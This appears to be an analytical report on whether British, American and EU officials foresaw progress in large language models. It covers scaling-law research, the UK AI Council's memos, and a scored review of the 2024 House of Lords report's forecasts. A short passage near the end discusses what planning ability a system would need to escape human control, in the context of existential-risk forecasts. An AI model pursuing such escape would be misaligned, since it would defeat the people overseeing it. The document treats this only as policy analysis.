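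| Promise of September 2021 | Due | Position in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a defence AI strategy | Within 3 months | Done |
| Publish a plan for checking that AI systems are trustworthy | Within 3 months | Done |
| Publish a review of the country's computing needs | Within 6 months | Review launched |
| Publish a white paper on regulating AI | Within 6 months | Expected towards the end of the year |
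| Set up horizon scanning on AI safety | Within 6 months | No mention |
| Work with security bodies and researchers to reduce catastrophic risks | 12 months or longer | No mention |

The action plan is detailed enough to cover an AI-assisted crop map of England, so lack of space does not explain the two omissions. Officials may have begun the horizon scanning without reporting it, but if they had met their own deadline, the plan was the obvious place to say so.

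The action plan did promise new measurements of how well the government was delivering its strategy and of the size of the British AI industry. Neither would have shown what the latest models could do, so an official with accurate figures for both could still have been surprised by ChatGPT.

The slow review of computing needs probably did more practical harm, because large computers take years to plan and build. The government committed £900 million to computing capacity only in its 2023 budget.

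### The AI Council's advice

The AI Council was a group of outside experts that had advised the UK government since 2019. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, it drafted a memo for ministers, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). The council thought the UK was already behind and would fall further behind if it did nothing. It wanted the country to develop "national and sovereign capability" in language models to avoid depending on American and Chinese companies. Among other things, it proposed that the public sector become an early customer and use its purchases to help British firms grow.

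The memo does not mention AGI, but the council expected the models to improve much faster in the coming years. It thought new threats could emerge within two to five years, such as models that find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. It also acknowledged that the models could reproduce harmful biases, state falsehoods and mislead people into thinking they were talking to a person.

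Blair and Hague's complaint that official advisers noticed language models only once they were headline news looks mostly fair on this evidence. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, was already working on these models with public bodies and companies. But the council recommended a national response only after what it described as five years of rapid progress.

Members of the council developed *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) in April 2023. The paper welcomed the taskforce that the government had just announced and proposed seven jobs for a national programme. The first was to provide a "proving ground" where experts could test models' abilities and limits before anyone deployed them. Others included helping British companies, encouraging careful use in public services and giving the security services access to the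 best systems.

They were still sceptical about the models' intelligence, writing that the answers were plausible but "not necessarily accurate or reliable" and that the models did not "display the type of intelligence expected from humans". They also observed that some of the most sophisticated abilities seemed to emerge only in very large models with very large amounts of data. Someone who accepted both points could doubt that these systems were close to human intelligence and still expect larger ones to have new abilities.

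Lawrence and colleagues quoted estimates that GPT-3 had cost between 5 and 12 million dollars to train. The UK government had by then invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, so even the higher estimate was less than 1 per cent of that. To build its own GPT-3, Britain would also have needed the right people, data and computers, but the government could probably have afforded a serious effort to understand such models well before 2023.

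### Ignorance, disagreement or inaction?

These documents record what institutions were willing to say in public. They cannot settle what officials privately believed, so Hibbard's suspicion remains unconfirmed. Not all of the institutions were governments. The Lords committee belonged to Parliament, and the American commission and the AI Council could only advise. Von der Leyen's account of what EU officials once expected is weaker evidence than any of these texts, because she gave it years later.

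Some of the relevant work may also be secret. NSCAI released more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests but withheld classified material, and the British strategy committed the government to treating "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". British intelligence agencies could have been following language models closely in 2022 without any public record. If they were, their work seems to have been little help to the government's expert advisers, who still asked for a testing ground the following spring.

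Ignorance of AGI is the least convincing explanation. The White House council cited research on AI safety, the Lords heard from Bostrom, and the American commission discussed GPT-3 within a year of its publication. Officials in 2016 and parliamentarians in 2018 knew that some people were worried about AGI, but they disagreed with them, as did most of the specialists they consulted. That is a good defence of their forecasts, though the council should have explained why it gave so little weight to its own survey.

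The British record from September 2021 to the end of 2022 is harder to defend. Ministers had described the risk, decided that it was worth monitoring and given themselves six months to set up horizon scanning, but their next report did not mention the horizon scanning. They seem not to have acted, at least in public. This supports the charge that Britain prepared too late, even if AGI was still decades away, because ministers had already decided that the work was worth doing. The same criticism would apply to the US government if it did not do the regular monitoring that the White House council recommended in 2016. Whether officials in either country should also have expected AGI sooner depends on how much the scaling experiments had shown by then.

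## What the scaling experiments showed before 2023

The companies running scaling experiments published most of their results, so officials could learn about scaling without secret information. Between December 2017 and March 2022, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind showed that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power. OpenAI also showed that a large enough model could do many tasks without special training for each one, though none of this work showed that AGI was near.

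### Early results on data and computing power

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported an unusually broad early test by the Chinese search company Baidu. The researchers trained models on subsets of increasing size from large training sets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, then measured the models' errors on new examples. The experiments used about 50 years' worth of processor time. In each field, error followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data cut the error by about the same percentage.

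For models that predict the next word, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about −0.066. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by about 14 per cent, and halving it would take roughly 39,000 times as much. A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also expected every model's error to eventually reach a floor that more data could not lower, though they had not reached it in any real application.

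Their paper appeared a few months before the House of Lords committee wondered, in 2018, whether deep learning would keep producing advances. The paper was good evidence that it would, but also that progress in language would be very expensive.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that companies were already paying for enormous increases in computing power. OpenAI estimated how many calculations went into training well-known AI systems, and found that the number for the largest had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that error is small compared with the total growth.

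OpenAI told policymakers that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term" and that work on safety and malicious use should start immediately. It admitted that cost would eventually limit the growth in compute, but the largest training runs still used hardware worth less than 10 million dollars. Within two months, an outside analysis, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), called the growth "astoundingly fast".

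The trend was a poor basis for predicting exact amounts of computing power. Ten years of doubling every 3.4 months would multiply computing power about 40 billion times, while doubling every six months, the pace Blair and Hague used in 2023, would multiply it about a million times. An official in 2018 could be fairly sure that training runs would keep growing for a while, but could not be sure how large they would be in 2028.

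### The power law for computing power

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers worked out how much an increase in computing power reduced a language model's error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Their law was

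L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the researchers divide text into pieces. The law assumes that developers have enough data and choose the best model size for their budget. If C grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so it falls by about 11 per cent.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, which means it typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 5 per cent. The table shows what the law implies as computing power grows.

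| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3.00 | 5 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 7 per cent |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 9 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 12 per cent |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 22 per cent |

A millionfold increase would therefore only halve the loss. But part of the loss will always remain, because nobody can predict other people's sentences perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that as a model gets close to that minimum, even a small improvement might make it much more capable.

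The relationship held across eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and the internal shape of the model made very little difference. This was probably the most useful finding for governments. Nobody could have planned for progress that depended on brilliant new designs, but a company that wanted a lower loss could buy more computing power.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave sceptics a good argument. They recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models and only a little on more data. Eventually, a model trained this way would have too little data to reach the loss that their law predicted. They expected the law to fail by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), but warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. By their rule for estimating computing power, OpenAI's GPT-3 used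 about 3,600 petaflop/s-days later that year. In mid-2020, a sceptic could therefore cite OpenAI's own researchers to argue that scaling might stall within another tenfold increase in computing power.

The experiments mainly measured prediction error, or loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which does not show which technologies are behind it. A model could reduce its loss by getting better at grammar and common phrases and still get the dose of a medicine wrong.

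### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 was a much better test of usefulness. Before it, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put an instruction, often with 10 to 100 examples, in the text GPT-3 had to continue, without changing the model's parameters.

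GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, compared with 55 for an earlier OpenAI model. On a trivia test, it answered 64 per cent of questions correctly without examples and 71 per cent with them, matching the best specially trained models that also had to answer from memory. It could also write short news articles that people had difficulty telling apart from human ones.

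Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On most tasks, performance improved fairly smoothly with size, and larger models benefited more from examples in the prompt. Four months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had raised the question of whether models that predict text better also do better on language tasks. The larger GPT-3 models were better at predicting text and at many tasks, which partly answered that question.

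The results were still uneven. Even the largest version struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and did badly on some tests of reading comprehension. Brown and colleagues worked for the company that had built the model, but they were quite open about its weaknesses. They worried that some test questions had appeared in the training data, though they found that this made little difference to most scores. They also warned readers not to treat the average across their 42 tests as a rigorous measure.

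GPT-3 gave governments strong evidence that one system could soon help with a wide range of written work. It was much weaker evidence about AGI, because tests of trivia or reading do not show whether a system can manage a project or recognise its own mistakes.

### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues turned out to be wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

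One reason for the disagreement was that the earlier team had used the same training schedule for every model. This made models trained on less text look worse than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested larger models, and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, the third shrinks as the training text grows, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have.

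DeepMind's researchers then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of their earlier Gopher, with the same amount of computing power.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
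| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic and MT-NLG on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, which was more than seven points higher than Gopher's score. Because it was smaller, it also took less computing power to run.

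The correction meant that companies could make better models without spending more on training, though a sceptic could fairly say that a "law" that needed correcting after two years was not much of a law. It also weakened the earlier reason to expect a stall, because the new method used far more data. The need for data then became a problem itself, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected any further scaling to require large, high-quality datasets.

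*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, challenged some of their fitted numbers and the precision they claimed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, but notes that it applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on much more text than that, because small models cost less to use.

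### The people who made the charge

James Phillips was well placed to know what Downing Street had heard, but he was also part of the government he criticised. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, he recalled starting work in Downing Street on 15 April 2020, a few weeks before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. He was a neuroscientist who had recently finished his PhD, and he thought he was the first science and technology lead in the prime minister's Policy Unit. The pandemic took up much of his first year.

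If Phillips is right that AI researchers warned his team, officials cannot say that companies had kept their concerns entirely secret. But he did not say exactly when these conversations happened or what his team did about them, and by the time he described them he was arguing for tougher regulation of AI companies.

Dominic Cummings, the chief adviser who brought Phillips into Downing Street, also knew about the subject. He had already discussed AGI safety in a blog post, *On the referendum #31*, and asked how large a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be. The problem may have been getting the civil service to act on this interest. Phillips told Statecraft that his team spent months in 2020 trying to persuade officials to use faster Covid tests, because the people in charge could not judge the scientific argument. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, similarly told the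 Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that very few senior civil servants had a deep background in science and technology.

In a June 2023 report, Blair and Hague made a broader accusation, blaming "existing government channels", though Verdict reported this as a criticism of the advisers on the AI Council and at the Alan Turing Institute. The two men had led opposing parties in the 2001 election, so the attack was not partisan, but they did want to reorganise British AI policy and proposed abolishing the AI Council, closing the Turing Institute's AI work and creating a national laboratory called Sentinel. Phillips, who co-wrote the report, had helped create the research agency ARIA, for which the report requested at least £2 billion a year.

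All of them had a reason to describe the existing system as a failure, though this doesn't make their accusation false. Adrian Smith, the Turing Institute's director, had a reason to defend it. Times Higher Education reported that he called their comments about the institute "ill-informed" and pointed to its work with industry and public bodies. His reply showed that the institute was active in AI, but not that it had warned ministers about large language models.

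Blair and Hague also undermined their own case by writing that AI was surprising even some of its pioneers and that nobody could predict its progress precisely. If so, officials could be excused for not predicting the exact course of events, but not for failing to follow the published research. Blair and Hague wanted ministers to prioritise advice from leading technology companies, which could make a government quicker to notice progress but also quicker to believe exaggerated claims. They recognised the companies' conflict of interest, and wanted more public research so that the state would have independent experts.

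### Three defences of officials

The first defence of governments that updated late is that most AI researchers also doubted that scaling would achieve so much. This is convincing for 2016 and 2018, when officials were repeating what most specialists told them. Forecasters later underestimated how well models would do on tests in 2022.

The argument that governments lacked evidence about scaling is much less convincing after GPT-3. By early 2022, Google, DeepMind, AI21 Labs, Microsoft and Nvidia had all trained models of at least 137 billion parameters. Many academics still doubted that this would lead to AGI, but several well-informed companies were clearly betting a lot of money that larger models would be better. British officials could also have asked DeepMind, which had its headquarters in London.

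The second defence is that the scaling results did not imply AGI. This was true throughout the period, as even Blair and Hague accepted. It is a good answer to the claim that officials should have expected AGI soon, but not an excuse for failing to prepare for better language models, which could affect fraud, education and office work without being anything like AGI.

In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2023, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argued that governments had funded AI, encouraged companies to use it and chosen to regulate it lightly, and so had not been left behind. Canada and France had national AI programmes, and Britain offered tax breaks. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. On this view, calling governments slow hides their responsibility for a situation they helped create.

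They were right that governments were not passive, but most of their examples concern AI in general. A government can spend heavily on a field without noticing which part of it is about to matter most. Some of their evidence also comes too late to support their argument, such as the $140 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI institutes in May 2023.

The EU's AI Act, an example of deliberate policy, may even support the claim that governments updated too late. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, after GPT-3, but the original scope left out general-purpose AI. The New Atlantis essay attributes this partly to lobbying by technology companies. If that is right, some EU officials knew about these systems and chose not to cover them. The EU still had to change the law's scope after ChatGPT appeared.

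### What a competent official could have concluded

In mid-2020, an official who had read the published work could have concluded that language models would very probably keep improving with size, at least through another tenfold increase in computing power. GPT-3 had also shown that such models could do many tasks without special training. This evidence should have made early AGI seem somewhat more likely but still improbable, as in the earlier example, where the official's estimate rose from 5 to 14 per cent.

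A sensible response would have been very cheap. The government could have asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 and hired a few specialists to test it on official work and on obvious misuses, such as writing fake news. The specialists could have repeated the tests each year and reported the results to ministers. A team of five would probably have cost less than £1 million a year. The pandemic excuses a delay of several months in 2020, but not one of two years.

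By the spring of 2022, GPT-3 looked much less like a lucky result. Several companies had built similar models, and Chinchilla had shown that a better training method could produce a more capable model with the same computing budget. The argument about scaling had also reached policy circles. *AI and Compute*, a report from the Washington research centre CSET, explained how quickly training runs had grown and examined how much longer computing power could drive progress. An official could still reasonably doubt that AGI would arrive within ten years, but should have expected much better language models within two or three.

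The scaling results justified a permanent testing team, regular conversations with DeepMind and OpenAI about unreleased models, and a quick decision on Britain's computing needs, but not emergency laws against AGI. The horizon scanning that the British government had promised was due in March 2022, the month Hoffmann and colleagues published their results, and would have been a cheap way to start.

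Such a team might not have found a reliable warning sign for AGI. In November 2023, McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government still had no warning indicators for the most catastrophic AI risks. Nobody could describe the steps leading to them as she could for a pandemic. But a team that had run tests since 2020 would at least have known what each new model could do.

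Officials could learn more about demand than about scaling from ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The release showed that ordinary people would use a language model if a company made it easy enough. By December, officials should have expected rapid adoption in schools and offices and more competition between developers. The AI Council reached a similar view in its memo that month.

Some of the strongest evidence about scaling was still private at the end of 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year but did not publish the *GPT-4 Technical Report* until March 2023. Shortly after training began, OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Officials could not yet read about this result, but they could have asked OpenAI what it was training and how well it expected the next model to perform.

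The evidence in December 2022 justified a well-funded team with access to unreleased models, and a plan for schools and public services. Britain announced its £100 million taskforce less than five months later, which was fast for a government. But by then it had to recruit specialists during a boom, although it could have started with a few in 2020.

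## The House of Lords report of 2024 and how its forecasts have fared

Less than ten months after Britain announced its £100 million AI taskforce, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had become too preoccupied with AI safety. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), also contains about a dozen forecasts, most of them for the following three years. They show what well-briefed British politicians expected of AI a year after ChatGPT's release.

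### The inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, the day the government announced it had disbanded the AI Council. The committee's 13 members heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, and visited Google and University College London. Their specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist whom an earlier Lords committee had cited in 2018 on the lack of progress towards AGI. The committee focused on language models and the next three years.

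At the first hearing, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), members asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, said that if he had to choose, he would call language models "underhyped". He said the computing power available to a model had grown 100 million-fold in ten years, and that people are bad at thinking about exponential growth. He expected up to another millionfold increase over the next decade. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models that others can download and adapt, thought this focus on ever-larger models overlooked what small firms and independent developers were doing with open ones.

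The committee expected language models to have effects comparable to the invention of the internet, but it did not say when this would happen or how to measure it. It made no forecast of its own for AGI.

### Had the government "pivoted too far"?

The committee complained mainly that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". In spring 2023, ministers had presented the taskforce as a way to build British capabilities and encourage the use of AI. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and stressed its role in evaluating risk. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, and its work on British capabilities and public services passed to other officials. Over the same months the government disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall,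 a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

The committee thought ministers were paying so much attention to extreme dangers that they neglected skills, competition and the ordinary harms of existing systems, such as fraud and disinformation. This is a charge of overcorrection, but it differs from the one against von der Leyen because the committee did not accuse ministers of believing that AGI was near.

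The best evidence for this was the state of the regulators. In March 2023 the government had promised central teams to help existing regulators deal with AI. At a hearing that November, officials from the communications and data protection regulators still did not seem to know the teams' status. The teams had 23 staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased AI systems, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. When the committee asked whether the government was expanding its defences against AI-assisted crime and disinformation, the government declined to give details.

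The evidence on spending was weaker. The AI Safety Institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, £100 million of it in the first two financial years. In the government's reply to the report, Donelan (2024), then the science and technology secretary, pointed out that ministers had committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure in 2023 alone. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that the government's work remained balanced even though its rhetoric had changed. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, admitted only that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. Tech Monitor reported that the committee's charge surprised industry observers, who already considered Britain relatively hands-off on AI regulation.

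The committee therefore showed that ministers' attention had shifted, but not that safety had taken much money away from anything else.

### Capture and groupthink

The committee also worried about whose advice had produced the shift. Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. It can result from lobbying, or from officials who know so little about a technology that they depend on a few companies to explain it. Groupthink has a similar effect, because one view becomes dominant and nobody systematically challenges it. The committee cited the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war for its lessons on groupthink.

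Some witnesses thought the companies building the most powerful models were steering the debate towards distant catastrophes. That could distract officials from copyright and bias, or lead to safety rules that new competitors could not afford. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel". The firm invests in technology companies, so it had an interest in light regulation. The committee acknowledged that organisations might profit from playing down risks as well as exaggerating them.

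Hogarth's appointment was an obvious case to examine because he had invested in companies in the field he now oversaw. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, and he had agreed with the government to sell some of them, but there was no deadline for publicly confirming the sales. The committee wanted this confirmation within six months of any similar appointment. It also wanted officials to use red teaming, in which people deliberately argue against a policy before the government adopts it.

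Donelan (2024) replied in a May letter that the government had brought technical experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator. In-house experts make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. They protect less against groupthink, because the institute had hired people who had worked at leading AI companies and may share those companies' assumptions.

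The committee was much less suspicious of optimistic claims, although a company that might exaggerate the dangers of AI to get favourable rules has at least as much reason to exaggerate the benefits. It repeated a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, warned at the launch that Britain could miss "a potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

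### Mandatory tests and a "blind spot"

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought ministers were too focused on safety, but it wanted tougher safety rules than they did. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early access to their models, and the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on such promises for long. The turmoil over OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 had shown that the people who made those promises could suddenly leave, and Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. It was also unclear what the government could do if a company released a dangerous model anyway.

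The committee proposed compulsory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. Officials would have clear powers to suspend a release, order a recall or make websites take a model down.

The committee called the lack of warning indicators for the most catastrophic risks an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe, with warning signs for each, "as an immediate priority". The committee was planning for catastrophe without treating it as likely.

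### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Donelan agreed that language models would change the world about as much as the internet had. She denied that the government's approach was unbalanced, and said that narrowly targeted legal requirements might be needed for the most powerful systems. But she said the government would not risk stifling innovation by "rushing to legislate" before it fully understood the risks.

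In her reply of 2 May, Stowell (2024) was pleased that the government shared the committee's view of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". She was much more critical of the government's work on copyright, which she called "inadequate and deteriorating" (UK Parliament, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*). The committee and the government largely agreed about where the technology was going, though they disagreed about priorities.

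The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Stowell saying that "our overall assessment looks sound". She thought AI would neither solve all the world's problems nor cause mass unemployment or the collapse of society. She also said that models had made huge advances in mathematics and reasoning within a few months and were becoming better at working on their own. She asked again for early warning indicators, but thought the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

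Others were more worried. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but said regulation was still needed because AI could pose a risk of human extinction. According to Hansard, Lord Strasburger was alarmed by the "breakneck pace" of development, and the committee's calm tone about the missing warning indicators did not convince him. Replying for the government, Lord Vallance, the science minister, said of AGI, "We are not there yet," and promised binding requirements for the developers of the most advanced models.

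Vallance's promise brought the government closer to the committee's position on legislation. The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026, when Lord Leong, speaking for the government, cited a recent warning by the head of MI5 as a sign that advanced AI had become relevant to national security (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026).

### What the forecasts meant

Less than ten months after the report appeared, Stowell called the assessment sound. The three-year period ends in February 2027, so there was much more evidence by December 2026 than when she spoke.

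Several forecasts use phrases from the British probability yardstick, such as "realistic possibility" and "highly likely". The committee never said it was using that scale, so the percentages in the table assume that its members meant these phrases as intelligence analysts do. The committee did call the categories in the government's National Risk Register a "helpful yardstick", but it used them to grade how much harm an event would do, not how likely it was. Each forecast is scored over the three years to February 2027 unless the table gives another period.

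| Forecast | Implied probability | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps that "eclipse today's state-of-the-art models" are "possible" | None given | Happened | Happened |
| "Realistic possibility" of "unexpected game-changing capability leaps" in solving real-world problems | 40 to 50 per cent | Arguable | Happened |
| "Highly likely" that increasingly advanced open models will proliferate | 80 to 90 per cent | Happened | Happened |
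| Open models "unlikely to outclass" the best closed ones across a suite of benchmarks | 25 to 35 per cent that they would | They had not | They had not; window open |
| Cost of developing a leading model "could reach" $600 million to $3 billion | None given | Unclear | Unclear; window open |
| Developers will exhaust high-quality public text | None given | Unclear | Unclear; window open |
| Some improvement in areas such as memory and complex tasks "highly likely" | 80 to 90 per cent | Happened | Happened |
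| "Some automation of model development may occur" | None given | Happened | Happened |
| "Realistic possibility" of integration with machines that move | 40 to 50 per cent | Happened | Happened |
| Catastrophe with more than 1,000 UK deaths "not likely" | Below about 50 per cent | None | None; window open |
| "Almost certain" that no existential catastrophe will occur | At most about 5 per cent that one would | None | None; window open |
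| "Highly likely" that none will occur within ten years | 10 to 20 per cent that one would | None | None; window open until February 2034 |

### Which results are informative

The forecast about open models is the most useful because it has a deadline, a comparison and an implied probability. Open models improved quickly, and Stowell remarked in 2024 on the pace of Chinese progress. But in December 2026 the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. With about two months left, the forecast will probably prove right.

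The committee was also right to expect large improvements. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored more than twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' test as GPT-4, the leading model for most of the inquiry. The committee set no threshold for "game-changing", so whether any improvement before 2026 qualified is a matter of judgement. By December 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to deny that this was a leap in solving practical problems.

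Some of the other successes were too easy to count for much. Hogarth had already told the committee that there were more than 100 models on the scale of GPT-3, so it took little foresight to expect open models to spread. The committee also noted "some evidence of progress already" in connecting language models to machines that move. The forecast of "some automation of model development" would have come true even if developers had used AI for only a small part of their work. By December 2026 AI was writing much of the leading developers' code, but the committee gets no extra credit for this because its forecast didn't suggest nearly so large a change.

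The forecasts about costs and text both came from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and they are hard to check. Brooks had told the committee that GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so Epoch's range was six to thirty times that amount. Companies rarely publish these costs, and the total depends on whether it includes staff, failed experiments and data centres. The committee wrote only that costs "could" reach this range, so even cheap models would not prove the forecast wrong.

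Outsiders also cannot see exactly which texts a company has used, so they cannot easily tell when it has run out. Epoch expected developers to turn to lower-quality sources or "more innovative techniques" when this happened. Developers have relied heavily on text written by other AI models, but they might have done so because it was useful, even with plenty of good human writing left.

Four of the forecasts have clear probability phrases and have already come true, which allows a rough Brier score. Taking the middle of each range, the committee gave 85 per cent to the spread of open models and to some technical improvement, and 45 per cent to game-changing leaps and to integration with moving machines. The squared errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.30, an average of about 0.16. This is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time. The two larger errors came from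 giving too low a probability to something that happened, so the committee underestimated AI's progress on these forecasts, but four forecasts that all depend on rapid progress are too few to support a broader conclusion.

### The forecasts of disaster

No AI catastrophe on the scale the committee described had happened in Britain by December 2026, but that is only weak evidence that the committee judged the risk well. The wording makes the forecast even harder to judge. "Not likely" is not on the yardstick and could mean anything from almost zero to nearly 50 per cent. The committee's statement that there was "no cause for panic" suggests a low figure, because a 30 per cent chance of thousands of deaths would justify alarm. The definition of a catastrophe also varies, from more than 1,000 deaths "and/or" damage above £10 billion in one passage to thousands of deaths and tens of billions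 in damage in the conclusions. A cyberattack that caused £12 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet the first definition but not the second.

The forecasts about existential risk, which the committee defined as a global threat to human life, are harder to test because a catastrophe might leave nobody to record that they were wrong. Three years without one would also be weak evidence that they were right, since almost everyone expected that, including most people who were very worried about the longer term.

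The committee's probabilities for existential catastrophe are also inconsistent, because they imply that one is more likely within ten years than over all time, which is impossible. The committee said it was "highly likely" that no such catastrophe would happen within ten years, which on the yardstick leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that one will. But it also described the chance of one ever happening as "remote", which means no more than about 5 per cent.

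The committee probably meant the lower figure. It cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, and if fewer than half of those cases ended in disaster, the risk would be below 5 per cent. In that case it should have written that it was "almost certain" there would be no catastrophe within ten years, as it did for three. The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", but a minister who knew the yardstick and took the report's words literally would have concluded that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034 was at least one in ten.

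### Russell's missing piece

Some of the committee's confidence rested on what language models could not yet do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that these models were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence. One missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance. Russell "could not say with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" to develop this ability.

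Agents have since acquired part of that ability. Stowell noticed the trend in November 2024. In early 2026 Todd still thought that AI had difficulty managing a project over several days, but by the end of that year agents were regularly completing a day's worth of skilled programming. This doesn't show that they can carry out the kind of plan Russell had in mind, because a programming task usually has a clear goal and tests that show whether the program works, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. A system trying to escape human control would need to plan for months against people who could change their tactics or switch it off.

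Russell's evidence has held up well because he identified an important weakness and refused to assume that it would last. The committee was less careful. It wrote that language models struggled with tasks involving many steps, one of the weaknesses that made existential risk seem distant, and thought some improvement in complex tasks highly likely within three years. Yet it did not consider how that improvement would affect its estimate for the next ten years.

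The other witnesses the committee cited for reassurance included the chief scientist of Cohere, which develops language models, and a policy director at Microsoft. They may well have been right, but given its concern about regulatory capture, the committee should have been as wary of companies that called their products safe as of those that called them dangerous.

### Did the committee correct an excess?

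On the evidence available in February 2024, the committee was right that the government was neglecting the regulators. Ministers had made them responsible for most of the rules on AI and then taken more than eight months to tell them what help they would get. The committee was also right to want a wider range of advisers, since the government had just closed two of its sources of independent advice.

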